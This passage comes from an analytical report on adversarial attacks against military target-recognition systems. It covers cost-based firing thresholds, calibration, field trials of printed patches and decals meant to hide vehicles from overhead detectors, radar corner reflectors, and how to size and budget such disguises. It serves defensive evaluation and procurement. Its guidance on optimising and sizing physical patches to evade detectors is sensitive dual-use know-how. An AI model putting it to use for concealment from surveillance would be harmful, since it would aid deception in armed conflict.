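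The average miss rate over attacked and unattacked tracks, which developers might prefer as a single figure, depends on how often the enemy attacks. If an enemy disguises one hostile track in a hundred, the average in the example rises only from 5 to 5.75 per cent. But an enemy who learns that the disguise works will use it more, as with the trucks under netting, and the average then climbs towards 80 per cent.

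Lowering the threshold is not a dependable remedy either. It recovers disguised targets whose scores have fallen slightly, but a threshold low enough to catch the patched vehicle in *ARMOR*, whose score fell almost to zero, would probably also flag a lot of harmless traffic.

Hartnett and colleagues showed by experiment that an attack can do more harm while causing fewer errors. They used ImageNet, a public collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and a neural network already trained to resist attacks. They made 100 of the classes "sensitive" to represent things that must not be overlooked, such as malignant tumours. They assigned a cost of 200 to mistaking a sensitive class for an ordinary one, 5 to the opposite mistake, and 1 or 2 to confusing classes within the same group.

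The network classified 68.3 per cent of clean images correctly, at an average cost of 6.47 per image. A conventional attack, which pushed each image towards a randomly chosen class, cut accuracy to 57.0 per cent and raised the average cost to 8.44. The researchers then designed an attack to raise cost directly, by pushing each image to a point where every label had a high expected cost. Accuracy was higher under this attack, at 60.1 per cent, but the average cost was 13.94, so ranking the two attacks by accuracy would have put the more dangerous one second.

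Under the expected-cost rule, the same network assigned the label with the lowest expected cost instead of the most likely label. This cut the average cost under the second attack from 13.94 to 3.50. Accuracy also fell, from 60.1 to 49.2 per cent, because the network gave many ordinary objects a sensitive label. The rule changes only the last step of the calculation, but a developer can also build the cost matrix into training.

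The exact figures mean little for defence because the costs were largely arbitrary, the researchers assigned classes to the sensitive group at random, and the attacker could alter every pixel and knew the cost matrix. The attack also worked on two networks that it had not used, though with less effect.

### Critical and non-critical errors

Laine and Bauer (2008), of the US Air Force Institute of Technology, argue in *A mathematical framework to optimize ATR systems with non-declarations and sensor fusion* that the cost of confusing hostile targets with friendly objects may be high but is difficult to quantify. To treat errors differently without assigning a cost to each, they set limits on errors. They tested the method on radar data from ten kinds of ground target.

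*Combat Identification Modeling Using Robust Optimization Techniques* (Kim, 2008) describes how this scheme sorts errors. Every object is the "target of the day" (the kind of enemy target the force most wants to find), another hostile object, or a friend or neutral. A critical error mistakes a friend or neutral for either kind of hostile object, or the reverse. Mistaking one kind of hostile object for the other is non-critical, because a weapon used on the wrong enemy vehicle is a smaller loss than one used on an ambulance. The system can also decline to label an object. The designers then look for settings that find the most true targets per unit of time, within limits on critical errors, non-critical errors and refusals to label.

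The scheme calculates the critical error rate only over the objects that receive a label. If a system examines 100 objects, labels 60 and makes three critical errors, the rate is 5 per cent. A designer can lower the rate by making the system decline more hard cases, so the limit on refusals is necessary. Laine (2005), in *Optimization of Automatic Target Recognition with a Reject Option*, found that performance depended on that limit, the base rates and the error rates the user would accept.

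Separating critical errors from the rest is clearly better than measuring only overall accuracy, but a system under attack also needs separate limits for wrongful shots and misses, which both count as critical errors. In the example of 10,000 tracks, the attack raises critical errors by only 7 per cent, from about 100 to 108, even though misses rise sixteenfold.

Averages that give more weight to serious errors have a similar weakness. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) notes that many correct low-risk items can dilute a single critical error in a weighted score. It recommends reporting critical errors separately and rejecting any system that exceeds a fixed limit, however good its average is. The same reasoning applies to a target-recognition system that labels thousands of lorries correctly but occasionally mislabels an ambulance.

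### Baggage screening and air defence

An airport's X-ray scanner and an air-defence battery are both used to detect rare threats, but the costs of their errors call for opposite thresholds. A false alarm at the airport takes a few minutes of searching to resolve, while a missed bomb could destroy an aircraft. If a missed bomb is a million times as bad as an unnecessary search, a bag is worth searching when the probability that it contains a bomb is above about one in a million.

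If one bag in 50 million contained a bomb, and a classifier had a 95 per cent detection rate and a 1 per cent false alarm rate, only about one alarm in 526,000 would be real, but every alarm would still justify a search. In the radar example, an alarm did not justify a shot at either threshold, even though the error rates were the same.

The airport can work this way because its alarm only sends a bag to staff for a search. The number of searchers sets the practical limit. If 1,000 bags pass each hour and the staff can open 50, the airport can lower the threshold until the scanner flags 5 per cent of the bags. An air-defence battery has fewer chances to check an alarm before firing, and it cannot undo a wrongful shot. Its base rate of real threats also changes sharply between a quiet day and a raid, so a threshold that was right in the morning may be badly wrong that night.

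Airports can also defend cheaply against a disguise that defeats the scanner, whether ordinary concealment or an optimised pattern, by searching some bags at random. This gives them a chance of finding the bomb however low its score is. An air-defence battery cannot fire at random, although it could send some low-scoring tracks for a second look if it had the time and the sensors.

### Uncertain costs and unreliable scores

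Nobody can precisely state the cost of shooting down a friendly aircraft. Hartnett and colleagues ask whether overlooking a malignant tumour is 10, 100 or 1,000 times worse than a false alarm, and leave the answer to whoever uses the system. For air defence, the factors Ralston lists include the attackers' payloads, the vulnerability of their likely targets and the political cost of killing one's own side. He thinks commanders cannot avoid some subjective judgement.

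Kim goes further and recommends maximising accuracy instead, because the cost approach is very subjective and the lowest-cost settings were typically also the most accurate. By accuracy he means the share of "enemy" labels that are correct. His evidence comes from a simulation in which no opponent attacked the classifier. The RAND experiment gives a reason to doubt that his advice holds under attack, since overall accuracy was not a reliable guide to cost there. His measure would also ignore most misses, because a system's "enemy" labels can all be correct even if it overlooks most of the enemy.

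Rough cost estimates are often good enough. If advisers agree only that a wrongful shot costs between 10 and 40 times as much as a miss, the threshold lies between 0.91 and 0.98. Any threshold in that range rules out firing on a track at 0.60 and allows it on a track at 0.99, so only tracks between 0.91 and 0.98 need discussion or a second look. A command that refuses to estimate costs still has to set a threshold, and that threshold implies a cost ratio that nobody has examined.

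Unreliable scores are a more serious problem, because the rule needs a true probability. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) defines a classifier as calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies on average. Suppose an overconfident system gives each track in a group a score of 0.96 when only 80 per cent of them are hostile. If a wrongful shot costs 20 and a miss costs 1, the system will fire at an expected cost of 4 per track, although holding fire would cost 0.8. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that thresholds calculated from costs cannot guarantee error rates when the probabilities are poorly calibrated.

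Engineers can correct some of this after training. Hartnett and colleagues used temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. It reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 5.5 to 1.6 percentage points on clean images. The attack designed to raise costs produced an average cost of 4.16 when only the attacker used calibrated probabilities, and 3.39 when the defender used them too.

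A change in the base rate also makes the scores inaccurate. If developers train a classifier on equal numbers of hostile and harmless tracks, a score of 0.95 may be correct for that mixture. Where only one track in 1,000 is hostile, the same evidence gives a probability of about 2 per cent that the track is hostile. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) explains that users of a calibrated classifier know how to move the threshold when the base rate or the cost ratio changes. But they need to know the new base rate, which an enemy preparing a raid will try to conceal.

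Leap (2008) observes in *A Confidence Paradigm for Classification Systems* that true probabilities are hard to estimate and that users often field a system in conditions quite different from those it was developed in. An optimised attack is an extreme case of this difference. Among ordinary tracks with a score of 0.01, perhaps one in a hundred is hostile. If an enemy can lower its missiles' scores to 0.01, that group will also contain most of the missiles in a raid, and calibration on clean data will not reveal this.

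### Harms that commanders may not trade

Some people would reject the calculation even with perfect figures. The expected-cost rule puts all harms on one scale, so a high enough cost for misses will justify firing at an object that is probably an airliner. Many moral traditions hold that avoiding a loss to one's own side does not justify knowingly putting civilians at such risk, and the law of armed conflict also restricts which harms a commander may weigh against each other.

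The usual answer is to set a fixed limit on wrongful shots first, then minimise cost within it. This meets the objection better than assigning wrongful shots a very large cost, because no number of prevented misses can justify exceeding the limit. It still requires choosing a number, because the only way to reduce the risk of a wrongful shot to zero is never to fire.

Strict error limits can also make a system identify fewer aircraft. Ralston examined a rule that allowed the system to call at most 1 per cent of friendly aircraft hostile and at most 1 per cent of hostile aircraft friendly, and required it to leave an aircraft unidentified when it could not stay within those limits. Even mediocre sensors could meet both limits, but they left a large fraction of the aircraft unidentified. A patrol with time to investigate can accept that, but a crew facing a possible missile still has to decide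 whether to fire at the unidentified track.

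## What physical attacks on military sensors have achieved

The 20 per cent detection rate in the example of a disguised raid was invented. Measuring a real rate means printing a pattern, putting it on a vehicle and filming it from above. Researchers have done this far less often than they have altered image files on a computer. *CBA* (2023), a paper on deceiving aerial detectors, called physical attacks of this kind "somewhat scarce".

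The main trials used civilian vehicles, printed paper and ordinary cameras, and their results conflict. In one, a printed sheet on a car's roof cut a detector's score by up to 80 per cent. In another, printed patches failed to hide a Jeep, and in a third, decals on model vehicles failed in every photograph that counted.

### RAND's image, Jeep and radar tests

The case for doubting the threat comes mainly from Zhang and colleagues at RAND. The part of their work most favourable to the attacker was a test on small photographs, in which accuracy fell from 73 per cent to between 8 and 18 per cent, depending on the attacker's knowledge. The pictures fall into ten classes, so random guessing would score 10 per cent. The researchers repeated the no-knowledge attack with a substitute model trained on blurred pictures, to imitate an opponent with a different sensor, and it still cut accuracy to 20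 per cent. Their method altered each image in a single step, so an attacker using more steps might have done more damage.

They also tried two defences, and each had a drawback. In the first, a defender splits its training data three ways, trains a model on each part and replaces the one in service if an enemy steals it. But each model learned from less data, and the no-knowledge attack cut their accuracy to between 10 and 12 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for a single model trained on all the data. The second defence, shuffling the pixels before classification, made the attacks much less effective but also reduced the model's own accuracy by 20 per cent.

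The attacker in these tests could edit the image file. For a more realistic test, the RAND team drove a Jeep Wrangler around a desert property in California while a drone filmed it, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres). Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, appear to describe the same trial in more detail. They used four versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely known detector. One was trained only on everyday photographs and was useless on overhead images. The others had additional training on satellite images, aerial pictures of cars, or drone pictures of a Humvee.

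The researchers first inserted the patches digitally. They measured the effect by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rises when a detector finds more of the real objects, reports fewer false ones and draws its boxes more accurately. The results for the larger of two patch sizes were:

| Additional training images | No patch | Random pattern | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
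| Cars from aircraft | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Humvee from a drone | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.02 |

The satellite version barely worked even without a patch. For the aircraft version, a random pattern alone removed 40 per cent of the score, because it covered part of the picture. In the Humvee test, average recall, the share of real objects found, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73. The detector still drew boxes around most of the Humvees, but its precision collapsed because it also reported many that were not there. The aircraft version was the only one in which the patch clearly hid vehicles that the detector could otherwise find, with recall falling from 0.62 to 0.01.

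The team then printed patches up to 4 feet (1.2 metres) square and fixed them to the Jeep's roof or laid them along its route. Hartnett and colleagues found no frame of drone footage in which the patches worked as intended. According to the RAND report, however, two versions of the detector identified the Jeep as two objects at a height of about 100 feet (30 metres), though the effect disappeared above that height. The accounts are consistent if a split box does not count as the intended effect. In neither account did the patches hide the vehicle, because an analyst would still have seen boxes over it.

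The researchers checked whether they had made a mistake. Phone photographs taken close to the printed patches did produce false detections, and patches inserted digitally into the desert footage also worked. The most likely cause of the failure was scale. One patch measured 160 pixels across, and each pixel of the satellite images covered 30 centimetres of ground, so the patch should have been 48 metres wide. The team printed it at about a fortieth of that size. In a separate digital test, shrinking a patch to 89.5 per cent of its original size removed its effect. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a useful patch might have to be at least as large as a football field, which would rule out putting one on a moving vehicle.

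RAND ran its radar test entirely in simulation. The researchers trained a detector to find and identify ten types of military vehicle in public radar images, and it reached a mean average precision of 57 per cent. They calculated the echo from a corner reflector, a three-sided piece of metal that sends radar energy back towards its source, and added it to the images at the centre of each vehicle. A reflector one foot wide cut the score to 32 per cent. Reflectors scattered at random around the scene had no measurable effect.

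After the team retrained the detector on vehicles with reflectors, its score recovered to 56 per cent. This is strong evidence that retraining works against this trick, but the test used the same kind of reflector in the same position as in training. The researchers did not test larger reflectors, which they expected could hide a vehicle completely. They also noted that a reflector makes a bright spot that simple software can find, so it may prompt a second look at the place the enemy wants to hide.

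Placing a reflector on a vehicle is ordinary deception, but RAND also tried to optimise the positions of three reflectors against the model. An existing search method worked badly, and trying many positions on a few images showed only that the reflectors were most effective when clustered near one vehicle. RAND's work therefore provides much weaker evidence about optimised radar attacks than about cheap metal reflectors.

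### Printed patches on cars

The strongest evidence that printed patches can work comes from Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. The researchers filmed a side street from a building, at a height of 40 metres, and a car park from a drone at 60 metres. They placed patches on three cars to try to hide them from YOLOv3, a 2018 detector that they had trained further on overhead pictures of cars.

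The patches tested were a sheet measuring about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on the car's roof, and three strips, each 3.2 metres long, on the ground around it. The attacker had full knowledge of the detector. The optimisation lowered the highest score the detector gave to anything in the picture, while varying the patches' size, rotation, brightness and contrast.

The researchers compared scores from separate videos made with and without the patches. Their main physical measure is the ratio

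$$\text{score ratio}=\frac{\text{average score with the patch}}{\text{average score without the patch}}$$

A ratio of 1 means no effect, and a ratio near 0 means the detector barely detects the car. For roof patches, the ratio ranged from 0.20 to 0.34 in the side street. In the car park, it was 0.21 for the blue car, 0.51 for the grey one and 0.75 for the white one. These ratios correspond to falls of 25 to 80 per cent, although the paper's text gives the upper end as 85 per cent.

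Woo and Lee's *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) concludes that digital patches remain effective after printing, but its table of physical results cites Du and colleagues and matches their figures one for one. The two papers also share a detector (YOLOv3), heights (40 and 60 metres), patch dimensions and video frame totals (5,225 and 2,126). The physical results therefore count as one field trial from 2021, and only the digital evidence from 2026 is new.

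For the digital tests, Woo and Lee measured the average proportional fall in score. If the detector gives object *i* a score of $s_i$ before the attack and $s'_i$ afterwards, and there are *n* objects, the measure is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{s_i-s'_i}{s_i}$$

In digital tests, an optimised roof patch lowered the score by 73 per cent on average, and strips around the car lowered it by 86 per cent. In the physical trial, the roof patch was more effective than the strips. On the white car in sunlight, it gave a ratio of 0.29, compared with 0.75 for the strips. Woo and Lee suggest that strips on the ground are easily misplaced or partly hidden, while a roof patch stays with the car. If so, defenders may not be able to tell from digital tests which attack should worry them most.

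The results also depend on the choice of measure. Patches optimised under simulated rain, snow and fog lowered the score by less than patches made without weather, and the paper concludes that weather simulation does not help the attacker. But mean average precision fell further with the weather-trained patches in every layout, for example to 4.1 per cent instead of 6.0 for the roof patch. Weather simulation therefore probably does help an attacker who cares about lost detections.

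### What a plain decal can do

Any object on a car's roof may confuse a detector, whatever its pattern. In Woo and Lee's digital test, a random pattern on the roof cut mean average precision from 56 to 20 per cent, and an optimised patch cut it from 56 to 6 per cent. The random pattern therefore caused a drop of 36 percentage points, compared with 50 for the optimised patch. Woo and Lee attribute the damage mainly to the optimised patterns, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

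Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, designed their study to separate the two effects. They simulated a city from above and put a decal two metres wide on a box truck and two pickups that had played no part in designing it. For comparison, they put an ordinary cargo design of the same size on the same vehicles. Their main measure is

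$$\text{net attack rate}=\text{losses with the optimised decal}-\text{losses with the ordinary decal}$$

where each term is the share of vehicles that the model found without a decal and lost with one.

The highest net rate among the four detectors was 0.026, for YOLOv8n, a more recent relative of the detector in the Australian trial. YOLOv8n lost 6.3 per cent of vehicles with the optimised decal and 3.7 per cent with the ordinary one. Reporting only the first figure would have more than doubled the apparent effect of the optimisation.

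Models that label each pixel were often more vulnerable than models that draw boxes. One had a net rate of 0.596, although it found only 27 per cent of the vehicles before any attack. Another, which users direct with a written description such as "a car", missed about a third of the vehicles it would otherwise have found when faced with the ordinary cargo design alone, which required no knowledge of the model and no optimisation.

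The low rates for detectors partly reflect limits the researchers placed on the attacker. The decal had to look like a plausible cargo marking and use a small set of colours. In one comparison on a pixel-labelling model, a full set of such limits reduced the success rate of a smaller decal from 0.042 to 0.001. An army willing to use conspicuous roof markings could ignore the need for a plausible design, so some patches might exceed the 0.026 rate.

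The decal also had to work on many vehicles and from many positions. When the researchers designed a separate patch for each of 24 images, the pixel-labelling model missed the vehicle every time. A single patch designed for all the vehicles, with no limits on its colours, succeeded on 58 per cent of the same images. A photograph of one failure is therefore weak evidence that a single printed pattern would work across an army's whole fleet.

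For the physical test, the team printed decals for two die-cast model vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, each showing a vehicle with and without its decal. They scaled the distances to imitate views from roughly 12 to 49 metres. In the 21 pairs where the equivalent height fell within the simulated range, the detector found the vehicle every time despite the decal.

Zero successes in 21 attempts do not mean a success rate of zero. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the upper bound is

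$$1-0.05^{1/21}\approx0.133$$

The simulation had predicted a success rate of 0.121, which is below this bound. If that were the true rate, 21 failures in a row would still occur about 7 per cent of the time. The calculation also treats the photographs as independent, but they came from only seven camera positions. If each position counted as one attempt, the upper bound would be about 0.35.

Shrestha and colleagues warn against applying their bound to full-size vehicles outdoors. They also report one success at close range, outside the 21 pairs, in which the detector's score fell from 0.570 to 0.356. They estimate that distinguishing their predicted rate from zero would require on the order of 100 pairs.

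### Why the results differ

The physical trials differed in almost every respect that could affect the result.

| | Hartnett and colleagues | Du and colleagues | Shrestha and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | One Jeep in a desert | Three cars in a street and a car park | Two die-cast models |
| Camera height | Mostly 120 m, sometimes lower | 40 m and 60 m | Equivalent of 21–49 m |
| Images used to design the patch | Public overhead images | Photographs of the same two places | A simulated city |
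| Measure | Inspection of video frames | Fall in average score | Share of detected vehicles lost |
| Result | No frame worked as intended | Falls of 25–80% | No losses in 21 pairs |

Patches work less well from further away because the camera records less of their detail. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulation, the printable decal defeated one pixel-labelling model 69 per cent of the time from 19 to 30 metres, but less than 4 per cent from 50 to 63 metres. It also worked less well from the side and never worked when the camera was more than 60 degrees from vertical.

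Height does not explain why the Australian patches worked and RAND's failed. Du and colleagues filmed from 40 and 60 metres, while RAND's patches stopped having any effect on the Jeep at about 30 metres. The roof patches were also similar in size. Lenses and image resolution may explain some of the difference in results, since they determine how many pixels the patch fills at a given height.

Preparation probably explains more of the difference. Du and colleagues designed their patches on hundreds of photographs of the street and car park where they would use them, taken from the same heights. RAND's team used public images of other places. It made all but one of its patches without random changes in size, angle or light, and varied only the size for the exception. RAND calls its test the best case for an attacker because its attacker knew the detector completely, but Du and colleagues also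 knew the place and the camera position, which may have helped more.

The two teams also designed their patches to do different things. RAND's method increased the detector's overall error, which in digital tests often produced many false detections. Hartnett and colleagues acknowledge that such a patch makes little sense on the roof of a vehicle one wants to hide, because it replaces one detection with several in the same spot. The Australian method directly lowered the score the detector used to decide whether to report a car.

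Lowering a detector's average score is easier than making it miss a vehicle. Suppose a detector gives an unpatched car a score of 0.90 and reports anything above 0.50. At the lowest ratio of patched to unpatched score in the Australian trial, 0.20, the score drops to 0.18 and the detector misses the car. At the highest ratio for a roof patch, 0.75, the score drops to about 0.67 and the detector still reports the car. The ratio also hides variation between frames, so a planner would need the share of frames in which the detector missed the car.

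The Australian field trial did not test a plain or randomly patterned sheet for comparison. In the team's digital tests, a random roof pattern lowered the average score by 29 per cent in the side street and 51 per cent in the car park, while the best optimised patches lowered it by 71 and 88 per cent. Part of the physical effect may therefore have come from simply covering the roof. Keeping the model secret cannot defend against a sheet that works without any knowledge of the model.

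### How far RAND's doubts hold

The physical evidence supports much of Zhang and colleagues' view that the academic literature overstates the risk from attacks designed to hide objects. Patches stopped working when the scale changed slightly, and an enemy usually cannot choose how high a surveillance drone flies or where its camera points. RAND adds that video gives a detector many chances to find a moving vehicle and that other kinds of sensor can check the result.

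Hartnett and colleagues go further and say that adversarial examples do not pose a serious threat to overhead detectors, at least with current models and methods. Their evidence is too limited for such a broad conclusion. They tested one vehicle at one site, judged some of the results by eye, and trained each detector for only one to eight hours on a single graphics processor. They also suspect that a far better-funded attacker would still struggle to make patches that work in a wide range of conditions, but they call this a conjecture. The Australian results are a good reason not to treat it as established, since a university team substantially lowered the scores of real cars using printed paper.

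Which study planners rely on makes a large difference. In the earlier example of ten hostile tracks, a net attack rate of 0.026 would raise the expected misses from 0.5 to about 0.75, and the classifier would still be well worth using. The best Australian results suggest that patches could push most vehicles' scores below the threshold in a familiar place. If they did, detection could fall below the 53 per cent needed in that example. The example concerned radar tracks, so the comparison only illustrates how much depends on the attack rate.

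RAND's report left decoys for later work, so its conclusion about hiding does not show whether an enemy could flood a detector with false targets. In the Jeep trial, the patches produced false detections when inserted digitally and when photographed up close with a phone, but none in the drone footage. This suggests that a printed decoy would have the same problem of scale as a printed disguise.

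Conventional decoys, like those of the 1991 Gulf War, avoid that problem because they copy the shape or radar echo of the real object. The ordinary camouflage that the Ukrainian drone maker blamed for missed targets has a similar advantage.

RAND compares these attacks and the responses to them with the electronic warfare of the Second World War, in which each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's radios and radars, and the side that reacted faster gained the advantage. Zhang and colleagues argue that a defender who detects an attack on a model can often retrain the model quickly, as they did with the radar reflectors. They estimate that software fixes and new tactics take days to weeks to develop. The time needed to notice the attack is much harder to predict and depends on spot checks, statistical alerts and luck. A pattern that works for only a month could still protect a missile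 unit through the opening of a war.

The risk is probably greatest at fixed sites. RAND thought very large patches might be feasible for stationary or semi-permanent targets, and the Australian team did best where it could photograph the scene in advance and knew the camera's position. The side defending an airfield or missile storage site has time to prepare, and many imaging satellites have predictable orbits. That side would still need a good substitute for the opponent's detector and a pattern large enough to be visible from orbit, and none of these trials tested either requirement.

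## How large a disturbance the system must withstand

RAND's printed patches failed to hide a Jeep, but a pattern painted across an airfield might succeed. A robustness requirement therefore has to state the perturbation budget, which is the set of input changes the system must withstand. If the budget is too small, the enemy uses a method outside it, and if it is too large, no classifier can meet the requirement.

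### Budgets measured in pixels

Most research treats the budget as a distance between the original image and the altered one. Let *x* be an image whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, *y* its correct label and *δ* the change an attacker makes. The attacker looks for the change that most increases the model's error *L* without exceeding a limit *ε*:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y)$$

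The subscript *p* indicates how to measure the change. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) defines three common measures. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, the $L_2$ norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the $L_0$ norm is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each one changes.

These measures can rank the same changes differently. In a greyscale image of 10,000 pixels, brightening every pixel by 0.01 gives an $L_\infty$ of 0.01, an $L_2$ of 1 and an $L_0$ of 10,000. Turning one black pixel white gives 1 on all three. An $L_2$ budget of 1 therefore allows either change.

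*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a physical reason for the per-pixel limit. Digital images often store only 256 levels of brightness, so a classifier should not respond to changes smaller than one level. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls this norm "a reasonable but arbitrary choice".

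Researchers adopted the norm limit mainly because it was convenient. If the change is small enough, the correct label stays the same, so they can test millions of altered images without relabelling them. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, recall that the 2014 paper used the norm limit as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate, in the hope that solutions would carry over to other problems. Goodfellow worked on both papers, and by 2018 he and his colleagues thought the solutions had not carried over.

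How much an image's pixels change is a poor guide to what an enemy can do. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible but is a large change by any of these norms. A drone's vibration could cause such a shift. A decal 36 pixels square covers only 0.14 per cent of a 1280 × 720 video frame, but it may change those pixels completely, so any small per-pixel limit excludes it. An $L_0$ limit of 1,296 pixels would include the decal, but also 1,296 separate dots scattered over the landscape, which nobody could paint.

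Gilmer and colleagues showed that a model can resist attacks within a norm limit and still fail against changes outside it. They tested a handwritten-digit classifier that nobody had yet defeated within its per-pixel limit of 0.3. When an attacker could change the background freely but had to leave the digit alone, the model misclassified every image. Drawing a random line across the image also worked, typically within six tries, and the attacker needed no knowledge of the model.

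Zhang and colleagues at RAND found something similar with software that identified speakers from recordings in Mandarin. The software was right 82 per cent of the time. An optimised attack, which added static too faint to hear, reduced this to 70 per cent. Plain white noise reduced it to 56 per cent, and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32 per cent. The optimised attack was at a disadvantage because its inventors had designed it for transcription software. Even so, a defender who prepared only for inaudible changes would have been unprepared for changes that reduced accuracy more.

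*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) defends the norm limit as precise, though "highly limited", and argues that a model which fails within it will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. The Jeep trial is a reason for caution about that argument, because digital patches defeated detectors that the printed ones did not. A norm test can find weaknesses with little effort, but its result does not establish how a system will perform against paint.

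### Budgets measured in paint and metal

Gilmer and colleagues propose describing attackers by what they must preserve. Some attackers must keep the altered input indistinguishable from the original, others must avoid looking suspicious, and others need only deliver a payload. The researchers could not find a convincing real case of the first kind.

The military cases fit this scheme fairly well. A smuggler's bag must not look suspicious to the person watching the X-ray screen, whereas a missile crew only needs its launcher to still work under the disguise. If analysts look only at the detections a model passes on, the disguise can be obvious to the human eye.

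Physical limits then replace the norm. Shrestha and colleagues measured one of these limits by printing a chart of 216 colours and scanning it. The printed colours were on average about 46 per cent less vivid than those requested. The decal also had to fit on one flat panel of the vehicle. A digital pattern of 256 × 256 cells, with three colour values in each, gives an attacker 196,608 numbers to choose, but together the limits on size, detail, colour and design reduced this to 1,386.

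Tighter limits do not always weaken an attack. Decals designed with the printer's measured colours were more effective than decals designed with an evenly spaced set of colours against three of six pixel-labelling models, and less effective against two of four detectors. The researchers tested two explanations, that the printed colours were duller and that there were fewer of them, and rejected both. A tester therefore needs to try attacks within the real limits instead of assuming that printing will weaken them.

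Against radar, an attacker is limited by how much they can change the reflected energy. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a metal corner reflector one foot (30 centimetres) wide can return as much energy as an object with a radar cross-section of 500 square metres. Each reflector works only from some directions, but reflectors are cheap enough that an attacker can set out several facing different ways. Reducing a vehicle's echo is much harder, since radar-absorbing paint is very costly.

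A norm treats an increase and a decrease of the same size as equal, so it cannot represent this difference. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019) proposes budgets that represent it by assigning separate costs to raising and lowering each measured quantity. A radar budget of this kind would allow large added echoes but only small reductions.

Radio transmitters are a harder case. Zhang and colleagues think a device that records and replays radar pulses could add false objects anywhere in a radar image if its operators tracked the radar very accurately. Such a device could deceive human analysts as well as software, so a requirement for the classifier alone cannot sensibly cover it.

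*The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) includes computing time in the attacker's budget, along with the size of the change, because an attack that takes days to compute is of little use in real time. The time available can range from months for an army designing a roof pattern before a war to a tiny fraction of a second for a jammer that must respond to each radar pulse.

The enemy decides how many decoys to build, but the defender controls the drone's height and camera angle. A requirement should state the height and angle too, because the same decal may fool the system from directly overhead but not from the side.

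### What the camera can resolve

Shrestha and colleagues give a formula for how much of a pattern's detail can reach a model:

$$\rho = \frac{R\,g}{s}$$

Here *R* is the number of pattern cells along one side of the decal, *s* is the length of that side in metres, and *g* is the ground sample distance, the width of ground that one image pixel covers, in metres per pixel. The result, *ρ*, is the number of pattern cells that fall within the width of one pixel. For their decal,

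$$\rho = \frac{256 \times 0.056}{2.0} \approx 7.17$$

Each cell is about 8 millimetres wide and each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres, so the camera averages about 51 cells (roughly 7 × 7) into one value. The researchers blur the pattern to match while designing it, so that the optimisation does not rely on fine detail that the camera would lose before it reached the model.

Dividing *s* by *g* gives the decal's width in the image, about 36 pixels. If the drone flies twice as high with the same lens, *g* doubles to 0.112 and the width halves to 18 pixels. To span 36 pixels again, the attacker would need a decal 4 metres wide. For a satellite with pixels of 30 centimetres, the decal would have to be almost 11 metres wide, far wider than any vehicle's roof.

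The calculation converts a physical size limit into a pixel limit that a tester can apply to images. If no enemy vehicle has a flat panel wider than 2.5 metres, no roof pattern will be wider than about 45 pixels at 0.056 metres per pixel. This assumes a sharp image taken from directly above, conditions that favour the attacker. The calculation does not show whether a 45-pixel pattern is enough to deceive the model.

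A defender can also make the attacker's task harder by using coarser images. Zhang and colleagues recommend processing each image at several scales, or building one model that recognises targets at the smallest possible scale, so that the enemy needs impractically large patterns. They consider a patch extremely unlikely to succeed at every scale. One of their own patches, designed to tolerate changes in size, did not hide the Jeep either. But coarser images also make real targets harder to recognise.

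### What an attack is worth

Physical limits rule out some attacks, but those that remain may not be worthwhile for an enemy. Gilmer and colleagues discuss the popular example of stickers that make a self-driving car misread a stop sign. Anyone who wants to cause a crash can instead knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light.

Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, build this reasoning into the budget. Their attackers change records such as bank transactions to get past a fraud detector. The attacker's utility is the gain from success, *g*(*x*), minus the cost of the change, and the attack goes ahead only if the utility is at least some margin *τ*. The most the attacker will spend on a given record is therefore

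$$\varepsilon(x) = g(x) - \tau$$

A fraudulent transfer of $2,000 justifies more effort than one of $200, so the budget varies from one record to the next. (In this formula *g* means gain, not ground sample distance.)

Kireev and colleagues assume that attackers can check whether a change works before they use it. An army usually cannot, so it has to multiply the value of success by its probability. If *V* is the value of a vehicle, Δ*P* the increase in its chance of surviving, *N* the number of vehicles, *F* the fixed cost of designing the pattern and *c* the cost of printing and fitting each copy, the attack pays when

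$$N\,\Delta P\,V > F + N\,c$$

Suppose a pattern costs $2 million to design and test and $500 per copy (both prices are invented), and that it raises a vehicle's chance of surviving by ten percentage points.

| | 200 lorries at $50,000 | 40 launchers at $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value saved | $1.0 million | $20 million |
| Cost of the attack | $2.1 million | $2.02 million |
| Smallest useful gain in survival | 21 points | About 1 point |

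The army would lose money by developing the pattern for the lorries alone, but developing it for the launchers is well worth the cost. Once the army has paid for the design, each copy for a lorry costs $500 and saves an expected $5,000, so if the same pattern works on both, the army will use it on the lorries too.

Planners should compare the attack with the enemy's next-best option, not with doing nothing. If a $5,000 net gave each launcher the same ten points, the army could equip all 40 for $200,000. It would then have no reason to design a pattern unless the pattern added at least one more point on top of the net.

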